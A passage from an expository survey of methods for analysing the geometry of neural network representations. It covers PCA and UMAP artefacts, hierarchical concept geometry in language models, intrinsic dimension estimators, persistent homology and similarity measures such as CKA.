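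Even a random walk forms an arch when plotted with PCA, because in a space of thousands of dimensions its steps are nearly perpendicular, as in the example with five stages. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein analyzed this case in 2018 and compared it with the path a network's weights take during training, which researchers often plot with PCA.

The similarity of neighbouring items is therefore enough to explain an arch of numbers or historical periods in a language model. A closed circle is harder to produce this way, and one can check for it without a picture. In the example, neighbouring stages are at distance 1 in the full space, while the first and last stages are at distance 2. On a true cycle, the first and last items are about as close as any other neighbours, so Sunday should be about as close to Monday as Tuesday is to Wednesday. If the similarity of two weekdays depended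 only on how many days apart they are in the cycle, the first two components would also have equal variance, whereas in the example the ratio is nearly four to one.

### Clusters that depend on the map

Neighbour-based maps can show clusters in pure noise. Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson showed this in 2016 with 500 points from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE drew the points in distinct clumps, because it placed each one close to its two or so nearest neighbours even though they were hardly nearer than the other points.

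Some data cannot be drawn on a flat map without distorting the distances between points. A thousand mutually perpendicular feature directions of length 1 are all the same distance apart, but a plane can hold at most three points that are equally far from one another. In any flat picture of a thousand distinct points, the largest distance must be at least 32 times the smallest, because only a limited number of points can fit close to any one point while staying apart from each other. Whatever method draws the map, some of these features will therefore appear closely related and others remote.

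Tara Chari and Lior Pachter (2023) made the best-known criticism of such maps in a paper about gene activity in single cells. They wrote a program that forces the data into any chosen outline, including an elephant, and reported that the elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on their measures of distance. In a 2024 reply, Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak agreed that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but argued that these were the wrong measures. When they checked how many of each cell's neighbours remained neighbours on the map, and whether cells of the same type stayed together, both methods clearly beat the elephant.

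The two sides largely agree about what UMAP plots can show. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the safety group Apollo Research, cites UMAP plots of SAE latents as evidence that it matters where a network places each feature. If latents with related meanings are neighbours on the map, that is fair support for the claim, because UMAP is designed to preserve neighbourhoods. The gaps between groups and the map's overall shape are not evidence until someone has measured them in the original high-dimensional space.

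### A worked case: are hierarchies perpendicular?

Chance can also mislead when a geometric finding comes from a formula rather than a picture. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent a set of categories such as mammal, bird and fish as the corners of a *simplex*, the shape that generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron. They also claimed that the levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular to each other.

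The theory concerns the final activation vector and the token vectors in the output layer. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the activation makes animal words more probable without changing the odds between any two animal words, or between any two other words. Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with this vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has an inner product of zero with it.

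The vector for "animal" then can't point more towards mammals than towards other animals, so it must be perpendicular to whatever distinguishes them. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 0, 1). The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are not perpendicular to each other, because both include the "animal" vector, and their cosine is ½.

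These right angles depend on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues use a *causal inner product*, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a speaker's sex and the language of the text, are perpendicular. They estimate it by *whitening* the token vectors, which means subtracting the average vector, then stretching and squeezing the space until the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction. An opposite adjustment to the activations keeps the model's predictions unchanged.

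They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents each token in 2,048 dimensions. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each category from its words. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as predicted. Results for a Llama 3 model were similar.

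They also calculated the effect of adding the vector from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06, though the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. At the output layer, such changes follow directly from the inner products between the vectors, whatever the text, so the calculation restates the geometry in terms of probabilities and isn't a separate test of the model's behaviour.

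### The same geometry from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that this geometry would appear almost anywhere. They ran the original code on lists of words for emotions and found that the directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. They then made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and these were also perpendicular and formed a simplex. The animal categories did the same when random numbers replaced the model's trained token vectors.

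Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Triangles and tetrahedra are simplices, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of random points practically always form a simplex. We therefore can't learn anything about the meaning of some categories' vectors from the fact that they form one.

The right angles have two sources. Unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero anyway, and whitening pushes the token vectors further towards this pattern. Golechha and colleagues illustrate it with six tokens in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. They call tokens a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and call token a a "lant". These invented categories then satisfy the theorem about hierarchies. (As printed, the example defines the vector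 for "blegg" as the sum of its three tokens, which gives an inner product of −2 where the theorem requires 0. It works if the vector is their average.)

Park and colleagues address much of this in the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, although they don't cite the critique. In one control, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine was far from zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If a child c and a random parent r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71, because c − r contains −r. The control shows that not every pair of categories would pass the test, but it doesn't show that meaning is the reason some pairs do.

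Their other, more revealing control shuffled the token vectors among the words. This destroys all meaning, but parents were still perpendicular to the differences between child and parent. An appendix explains why, using a "parent" list of dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist and diamond, and a "child" list of the first three. Suppose the six vectors are perpendicular to one another, with length 1, and each list's vector is the average of its members' vectors. The inner product of the child with the parent is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6. The inner product of the parent with itself is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. So the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent just because one list contains the other.

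To break this connection, they estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of the words, so a child's sample was no longer part of its parent's. The cosines were then around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and still near zero for the original ones. A cosine of −0.2 is roughly what chance predicts. For perpendicular random vectors averaged in this way, the expected cosine is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if three times as many. The original vectors differ from chance because animal words share a component, so two different samples of them have nearly the same average.

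This is evidence that words with related meanings have related vectors, which researchers have known since the word vectors of the 2010s. It is less clear whether it also supports the finer claim about right angles. Suppose half of all animal words are mammals and half are birds, and "animal" is the average of the two category vectors. If "mammal" minus "animal" has an inner product of 0.3 with "animal", then "bird" minus "animal" must have an inner product of −0.3. When a parent is the average of its children, these values cancel for any vectors, so only their spread around zero is informative. Park and colleagues do report values near zero for individual categories. A useful further test would compare that spread with the spread for made-up categories whose words also have similar vectors.

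The strongest evidence against the sceptical view comes from words left out of the estimates. A category with a hundred words sets only a hundred conditions on a vector with 2,048 entries, so one can always find a vector that has the same inner product with every word on the list, however absurd the list. Nonsense categories therefore look tidy when a plot shows the same words that determined the vector. But Park and colleagues also estimated each vector from 70 per cent of a category's words and tested it on the remaining 30 per cent. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words averaged close to 1, but close to 0 when the vectors were shuffled among the words. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors, but not after shuffling. This similarity is hard to get by chance in 2,048 dimensions, where unrelated vectors tend to be nearly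 at right angles.

The result for joy and sadness is weaker evidence against this theory than it seems, because the theory's vector for "joy" separates joyful words from all others, so "grief" counts as not joyful in the same way as "table" does. We would expect opposite directions only for a scale that runs from sad to happy. Still, Golechha and colleagues reasonably object that a metric in which opposites look unrelated is a poor guide for steering a model from one towards the other.

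Even a simplex that results from training may have little to do with hierarchies. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on *neural collapse*, in which training a classifier moves its final-layer representations of the classes to the corners of a simplex. Later work finds a similar tendency in networks trained to predict the next token.

### Angles need a metric

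When Park and colleagues repeated their analysis without whitening, using ordinary angles after subtracting the average, the right angles disappeared. Yao and colleagues noted that a change of coordinates can alter angles without altering what the network computes, so neither set of angles is wrong.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much the cosine similarity between activations depends on the choice of coordinates in small image classifiers. If a layer's activation is h and the next step computes Wh, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged for any invertible matrix D. But the inner product of two activations u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀDᵀDv, so choosing D amounts to choosing a metric. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one such replacement left every prediction the same but changed the cosine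 between two activations by 0.13 on average.

It also changed which images were neighbours. Cain listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the distortion, then divided the number of images in both lists by the number in at least one. The average was 0.72. Two lists of ten with this score share 8.4 members, so about 16 per cent of neighbours changed, not roughly 28 per cent as Cain concludes. In a network for colour photographs, a stronger distortion, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, gave 37 per cent of the images a different nearest neighbour. A t-SNE or UMAP plot is built from these neighbours, so it also depends on the choice of metric.

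Whitening is one way to choose a metric, but it requires deciding what to whiten. Park and colleagues whiten the token vectors and count every token in the vocabulary equally, so an obscure fragment has as much influence as "the". Weighting tokens by frequency would give different angles. Cain whitens the activations instead.

The network itself may limit the choice. Most transformer layers first divide the residual stream by its ordinary length, or by something close to it. A general D changes lengths unevenly, so the next weights alone can't undo its effect. Ordinary length therefore matters somewhat inside such models, and Cain acknowledges that normalization could restrict the freedom he describes. His experiments study one hidden layer at a time in networks without normalization.

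Some properties don't depend on the metric. Any invertible linear map takes planes to planes, parallelograms to parallelograms and simplices to simplices. It may turn a circle into an ellipse, but the points keep their order around the curve. Claims about such properties are safer than claims about angles, unless the properties would appear by chance anyway, as simplices do.

### Null models for geometric claims

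A null model is data or a network that lacks the claimed structure but goes through exactly the same analysis. Three are especially useful, and each removes something different.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | All the vectors | The link between vectors and meanings |
| Random vectors with matched covariance | The variance in every direction | Any shape beyond that |
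| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Everything learned in training |

Shuffling works well for testing claims about order. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, if we ignore the starting point and the direction of travel, so the probability that a model's weekdays would appear in calendar order by chance is 1 in 360. For the twelve months, it is 1 in about 20 million. But the arch from the five-stage example would also pass this test, since its points are in order. To rule out an arch, we need to compare the model's data with equally smooth data that are not cyclic, or check the distance between the first and last items.

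A normal distribution with the same covariance as the data is the natural null model for rings and clusters. If the data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the matching normal distribution has the same variance in both directions, and about 22 per cent of its points would fall within half a radius of the centre, where the circle has none. But a sample of only seven normal points leaves that area empty 17 per cent of the time, and a sample of twelve does so 5 per cent of the time. A hole in a plot of seven averages is therefore poor evidence for a ring, and the order of the points is much better evidence. The percentage of variance in the first two components can't distinguish a ring from the null model, because data with the same covariance have the same percentage.

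Networks with random weights are a useful comparison because some structure comes from the input, as comparing SAEs on trained and random transformers showed. For the token vectors in the output layer, replacing the vectors with random numbers is a stricter test than it appears, because whitening and nested word lists can produce right angles even from random numbers.

Data from the null model should also go through the search that led to the finding. A commenter on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes looking at about 2,000 clusters of SAE latents from the language model Mistral-7B, of which only the days of the week and the months of the year looked clearly interesting. If chance produced a convincing ring in one cluster out of a thousand, a search of this size would find about two. Chance is an unlikely explanation here because days of the week and months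 of the year really are cyclic. The commenter adds that other clusters may have interesting geometry that PCA plots don't reveal.

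## Statistical measurement: dimension, holes and distances

Researchers can also describe a cloud of activations with numbers calculated from all its dimensions at once. These measures avoid the distortions of a flat plot, but they depend on how many points there are and how far apart they are, and none of them measures the number of features.

### How widely the points spread

The *participation ratio* measures how many directions share the variance of the data. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

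(Σλ)² / Σλ²

When D of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, this gives D. For variances of 8, 1 and 1 it gives 10²/66, or about 1.5, because the points vary mostly along one of their three dimensions. A tiny fourth variance would hardly change the result.

The participation ratio can't exceed the width of the layer, however many features the layer stores. If the million features of the running example are independent, equally variable and randomly directed, the ratio is about 4,079. If the layer stored only 4,096 independent, equally variable features at right angles, with no superposition, the ratio would be 4,096.

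Small samples give values that are too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for the size of this error. For a language model, where we can read every neuron, the rule reduces to

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/(true value)

where P is the number of inputs. If the true value is 100, then 48 inputs give an estimate of about 32, and 483 inputs give about 83. In brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons, the number of recorded neurons adds another term of the same kind.

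The error arises because the usual formula combines each input's activation with itself as well as with the activations of other inputs. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over combinations of different inputs. They tested this on a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell.

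### How many ways a point can vary

A thread coiled in a box spreads over three dimensions, but an ant on it can only move forwards or backwards, so the thread's *intrinsic dimension* is 1. The neuroscience review *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) distinguishes this local quantity from embedding dimensionality, which is 3 for the thread.

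The most popular way to estimate intrinsic dimension is *TwoNN*, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and calculates the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.

This ratio depends on the dimension because of how volume grows. In D dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power D. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it is closer than r₂/μ is therefore 1/μᴰ. It follows that ln μ averages 1/D, which gives the estimate

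D ≈ N / Σ ln μ

for N points. If ln μ averages 0.05, the estimate is 20, and the second neighbour is typically about 5 per cent further away than the first. On a flat surface ln μ averages 0.5, and the second neighbour is typically 65 per cent further away. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) describes a version that fits a straight line to the logarithms of the ratios. One can also use the median ratio alone, since ln 2 divided by its logarithm is another estimate of D. A median of 1.035 gives about 20.

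Noise can greatly raise TwoNN's estimate. Suppose 10,000 points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 0.0006 apart, and noise in all 4,096 dimensions moves each point by about 0.01. The noise is much larger than the gaps, so it determines which points are neighbours, and TwoNN's estimate will be far above the circle's one dimension. Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on noisy artificial data and found that it greatly overestimated the true local dimension.

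Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, reduce this problem by using more distant neighbours. Their estimator, *Gride*, might compare the distance to a point's 64th neighbour with the distance to its 128th. Researchers can repeat the calculation at several scales and look for a range over which the estimated dimension stays about the same. But if the scale is too large, the curvature of the data also distorts the estimate.

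When the true dimension is high, estimates are usually too low instead. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that TwoNN and a related estimator fall further below the true dimension as it rises. Adding data helps very slowly, because halving the typical distance between neighbours in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points.

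### Dimension across the layers of a language model

In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of image classifiers. In 2023, Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in transformers for proteins and images.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed early study of intrinsic dimension in language models. They gave five models, each with 32 layers of width 4,096, thousands of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text. For each passage they recorded the activation at the last token, the only token whose activation can contain information about the whole passage. The intrinsic dimension of these activations, measured with Gride, was in the tens. It peaked between about layer 6 and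 layer 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT.

The peak was much lower when the words of the text were shuffled, and untrained models had no peak. In Pythia, the peak grew during training. It also occurred roughly where probes began to do well at detecting grammar and meaning. These results are good evidence that the peak reflects something the models learned about language.

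Later estimates are similarly small. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions from 5 to 38 in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) finds intrinsic dimensions of 1 to 3 per cent of the width in six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used TwoNN to compare closely matched sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One set joined four clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting…". The other replaced each "and" with "that", which nests each later clause inside the one before it. The two sets had about the same intrinsic dimension in early layers, but from around the layers where dimension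 usually peaks onwards, the nested sentences had a higher dimension in every model.

The comparison was less clear for sentences with a clause nested in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". These started with a higher dimension than sentences like "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", but after the peak the difference disappeared or, in four of the six models, reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the last token mattered, since it is inside the nested clause only in the second example. Dimension also depended largely on length and was highest for passages of 100 words.

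Researchers can also measure the cloud formed by all the tokens in a single prompt. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that this cloud's dimension also peaks in the early to middle layers but rises when the tokens are shuffled, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the dimension. The results are compatible because Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues measured how tokens differ within a text, while Cheng and colleagues measured how whole passages differ from one another. A layer's intrinsic dimension therefore depends on which points are measured.

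### What the estimates respond to

The choice of words can change the measured dimension as much as their part of speech does. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared 10,000 activations for nouns with 10,000 for prepositions in Qwen3-8B, taking the last token of each passage. Nouns had a clearly higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

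Activations for the same word tend to lie close together, so the outcome depends on whether an estimator's neighbourhood extends beyond one word. Suppose a sample of N activations contains n different words, with N/n examples of each. If the estimator looks as far as the kth neighbour, it begins to reach other words when

n = N/k

For 10,000 activations and k = 128, the threshold is 78 words. The estimate describes how one word varies between contexts if there are fewer words than this, and how the words are arranged if there are more.

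The unmatched comparison had only about four examples of each noun on average, but more than 200 of each preposition. Neighbourhoods of 128 points therefore had to include many different nouns, while those of common prepositions could stay within one word, so the two numbers measured different things.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula with samples of 1 to 10,000 nouns and six values of k, from 16 to 512. The formula, which has no fitted parameters, correctly predicted where the estimates changed, and the same pattern appeared in seven other models. Its underlying assumption holds less well in late layers. Same-word neighbours made up nearly all of the relevant neighbourhood in early and middle layers, but only 20 to 40 per cent by the final layer in the samples with the most varied words.

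Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic problem. The true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, so the rising half of the well-known hump can't be a rise in true dimension. Nearly all the operations in a network are *Lipschitz*, meaning that they never stretch distances by more than some fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a surface, but it can't turn a line into one. A language model also has a finite vocabulary, so texts of limited length give a finite set of points, which has dimension zero.

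To find the cause, they gave 10,000 Wikipedia prompts to Llama, Mistral and Pythia models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1.0 and 1.1, for example, ln μ is 0.095. If both distances grow by 1, it falls to 0.049. If these values were typical of the cloud, its estimated dimension would rise from about 10 to about 20.

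The estimates also rose and fell with an entropy of the variances along the principal components, which measures how evenly the variance is spread. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the hump mostly reflects variance spreading over more directions and then concentrating again. The participation ratio measures much the same thing as this entropy, which may be why it has a similar profile in Llama 3.

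The theorem concerns dimension at infinitely small scales, but we can also estimate dimension at the scale at which texts actually differ. If a ribbon is 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, any estimator given 100 points on it will find a dimension of about 1. If a layer makes the ribbon a thousand times wider, the estimate for the same points will rise to about 2. The true dimension was always 2, but the network has made a difference between texts much easier to read. An increase in estimated dimension can therefore be informative, as long as we don't take it for an increase in the true dimension.

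### Few local directions, many features

Sparse features can produce a low local dimension even when there are many of them. An intrinsic dimension of 20 in a layer of width 4,096 therefore doesn't rule out superposition, even though activations that vary in only 20 ways would seem to leave no need to compress thousands of features into the layer.

The number of features, the intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio can all differ. For example, if five features have directions that point to the corners of a pentagon, and only one is active at a time, with varying strength, the activations form a star with five arms. Each arm is a line, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Together, the arms spread evenly over the plane, so the participation ratio is 2.

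The same reasoning applies to 10,000 features of which 20 are active at a time. While the same 20 stay active, the activation can vary in 20 ways, one for each feature's strength, so its possible values form a 20-dimensional piece of the space. A different set of 20 gives another such piece, in other directions. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ such sets, and together their pieces extend through the whole space.

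However, TwoNN wouldn't give an estimate of 20 for such data. To get 20, it would need a point and its two nearest neighbours to lie in the same piece. A sample of 10,000 activations would almost never contain two with the same 20 active features, so TwoNN would measure distances between different pieces. If active features all have the value 1 and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate would be well above 100 by a rough calculation.

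Sparsity removes the contradiction, but it doesn't by itself explain the low intrinsic dimensions measured in language models. Many features occur together in real text, so two similar passages may share most of their active features, which would lower the estimates. The estimates could also be low because a few directions hold most of the variance. In either case, we can't infer k, the number of active features, from them.

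The table compares the pentagon with two other arrangements in a plane.

| Arrangement | Features | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features that vary independently and equally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Five features at the corners of a pentagon, one active at a time | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| A point that moves around a circle | 1 or 2, depending on the definition | 2 | 1 |

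The star and the circle have the same participation ratio and the same intrinsic dimension, but different numbers of features.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

A manifold has no corners or branches, and up close it looks like flat space of a fixed dimension. The star fails this condition at its centre, where five arms meet. Many methods for studying language models assume that activations or token vectors lie on a manifold. An estimator of intrinsic dimension can't test this assumption, because it returns a number for any cloud of points.

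Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, developed a test for the vectors that represent a model's input tokens. They draw a ball around each token and count the other tokens inside as the radius grows. On a manifold of dimension D, the count grows roughly as the radius to the power D, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of the radius is roughly a straight line with slope D. If doubling the radius raises the count from 10 to 40, the slope is 2. If doubling it again raises the count to 320, the slope has increased to 3.

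A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. A significant increase, as in this example, is also evidence against a *fibre bundle*, a more general structure that can have one dimension at short distances and a lower one at longer distances. The researchers used a strict significance level of 0.001.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension at smaller radii | Median dimension at larger radii |
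|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in 700 to 1,000 fails the test. A single genuine failure rules out a smooth manifold, but passing doesn't show that the area around a token is smooth. Robinson and colleagues also point to the wide variation in local dimension, which would be the same everywhere on a connected manifold. In GPT-2, a quarter of tokens have a dimension of 20 or less at smaller radii, and another quarter have 531 or more.

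These dimensions are hard to take literally. A slope of 4,096 means that increasing the radius by 0.1% multiplies the count by about 60. A slope like this would appear if most tokens were nearly the same distance from each other, as random vectors of equal length are in a space with this many dimensions. Llemma and Mistral have the same set of tokens, so the large difference in dimension between them must come from how their vectors were trained.

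A failure can also mean that the tokens lie on a manifold with very sharp bends. The test applies only up to a radius that depends on how sharply the manifold curves. The researchers chose this radius by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. They argue that models will respond less predictably to prompts with irregular tokens, but leave experiments on this to future work.

The result concerns the vectors that enter the first layer. Mabrok accepts it and proposes that activations lie on a smooth manifold from the first layer onwards. His measurements of dimension and curvature are compatible with this, but he didn't apply a test like the one the token vectors failed. Robinson and colleagues prove that context can't permanently remove the irregularities from sequences of token vectors that the model hasn't yet processed. If the sequences of one length form a manifold, those one token longer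 can't, because combining a manifold with a non-manifold doesn't give a manifold. The proof that irregularities can persist into the output needs further assumptions, which only Mistral and Pythia meet at smaller radii.

### Loops and cavities

*Persistent homology* finds the holes in a cloud of points. It places a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls touch, separate pieces merge, and the merged balls may enclose a hole that closes as they grow larger. The method records the radius at which each piece or hole appears and disappears. The resulting list is called a *barcode*.

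Seven points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, an idealized version of the days of the week, are each 0.87 from their nearest neighbours. Balls centred on the points touch when their radius is 0.43 and enclose a hole, which closes when the balls reach the centre of the circle at a radius of 1. The barcode therefore has one loop that lasts from 0.43 to 1. The star with five arms has no lasting loop, so homology distinguishes it from the circle, but the two measures of dimension can't.

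*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) applies the method to activations with a common shortcut that uses only the distances between points. It connects two points when their distance is at most ε, and fills in a triangle when all three of its corners are connected. With this rule, a straight progression that PCA shows as an arch is not mistaken for a loop. In the five-stage example, each stage is at distance 1 from the next and 1.41 from the one after that. When ε reaches 1.41 and connects the first stage to the third, both are already connected to the second, so the triangle fills in and no loop forms.

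The 2026 paper looks only for separate pieces and loops, which is common because finding higher-dimensional holes takes much more computation. This would not be enough to identify a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus has two independent loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole, but so do two rings that touch at a point. The torus differs from the rings because it also encloses a cavity, the inside of the tube.

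As with the circle of months, a clear loop doesn't show how many features there are. A barcode also depends on the metric and the sample. Small loops appear by chance in almost any point cloud, so researchers have to compare the loops' lifetimes with those from a null model.

### A torus that theory predicted

The best demonstration of persistent homology comes from neuroscience. Each *grid cell* in a rat's brain is active at regularly spaced places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor as the animal moves. Cells in the same group, called a module, share the same spacing and orientation but have different offsets.

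The repetition implies that the cells' joint activity lies on a torus. If the rat moves by one full repeat of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to the same activity, as if the rat had left one side of a tile and re-entered from the opposite side. Joining the opposite sides of a tile gives a torus. *Continuous attractor* models also predict that connections between the cells keep their joint activity on this torus even without sensory input.

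Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested the prediction in three rats, using probes that record hundreds of grid cells at once. For each of six modules, with 66 to 189 grid cells each, they reduced the activity to six principal components and calculated a barcode. All six barcodes had the four long bars of a torus: one for a single connected piece, two for loops and one for a cavity. As a null model, they shifted each cell's activity in time relative to the others and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. None of these runs produced a bar as long as any of the four.

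An idealized model shows why six components are a reasonable choice. *Hexagons all the way down* treats each cell's activity as the sum of three waves that cross the floor in different directions, with cells in a module differing only in their offsets. Every cell's activity is then a weighted sum of the same six functions, the sine and cosine of each wave. A module of 149 cells would therefore span six dimensions but have an intrinsic dimension of two, because its activity, like the rat's position, could vary in only two ways at any point.

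The more demanding prediction is that the torus should persist when the animal isn't moving through space. It appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module that showed no torus in either state had only 72 cells, which may have been too few. Cells also kept similar positions on the torus across environments. A cell's position differed by 32 degrees on average between an open floor and a wheel-shaped track, compared with 136 degrees when the researchers matched cells at random.

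*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports the torus in mice, including while they ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. Why the torus appears is still under investigation. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic brain activity plays a key part in producing it. The four bars don't strictly prove that the shape is a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* explains that homology determines a surface's shape only if the surface is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and has two distinct sides.

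The result is convincing mainly because the researchers knew which four bars to look for and what else should be true if the bars were real. Someone searching thousands of groups of features for an interesting barcode knows neither.

### Comparing two sets of distances

Other methods test whether two layers, or two networks, arrange the same inputs in the same way. They compare the relations between inputs rather than individual activations, since the layers may have different widths and their neurons need not correspond.

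*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares two layers by listing the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each layer and correlating the two lists. If the pairwise distances between three texts are 1, 3 and 4 in one layer and 2, 6 and 8 in the other, the correlation is 1.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, uses inner products instead. One subtracts the average activation in each layer and makes a table of the inner products between all pairs of inputs. With K and L for the two tables, the similarity is

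CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

Suppose one layer places three texts on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and another places them at the corners of a triangle, each at distance 1 from its centre. In the first layer's table of inner products, the entry for the two outer texts is −1, the entry for each outer text with itself is 1, and the rest are 0. In the second layer's table, the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are −½. The formula gives 3/√(4 × 4.5), or 0.71. Rotating a layer or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score, but a general change of coordinates does.

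Small samples can make unrelated layers look almost identical, because the products of inputs with themselves dominate both tables. For two independent sets of random points in 4,096 dimensions, CKA is about 0.98 with 100 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000. A high score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for unrelated data of the same size.

Cheng and colleagues preferred a measure called *information imbalance*. For each input, they find its nearest neighbour in layer A and check how that neighbour ranks by distance from the input in layer B. The imbalance is twice the average rank divided by the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, an average rank of 500 gives an imbalance of 0.1, so closeness in A strongly predicts closeness in B. An average rank of 5,000 gives 1, so closeness in A does not predict closeness in B.

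Unlike RSA and CKA, this measure can give a different result from A to B than from B to A. If A stores the day and the month while B stores only the day, neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, but neighbours in B may be months apart in A. Cheng and colleagues found that closeness in the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension was a poor predictor of closeness in the first layer, which suggests that those layers no longer group texts by their surface form. It was a good predictor of closeness in the same layers of other models. When they repeated the comparison with CKA and RSA, CKA gave broadly similar results, but they could not interpret the RSA results.

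None of these scores identifies which features two layers share, and the scores can barely change when a feature is lost. Suppose one layer has 100 perpendicular features with equal variance, and the next layer keeps 99 of them unchanged and drops the other. The CKA between the two layers is 0.995, even if the network's answer depends on the missing feature.

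## Intervention experiments: circles and curves that models use

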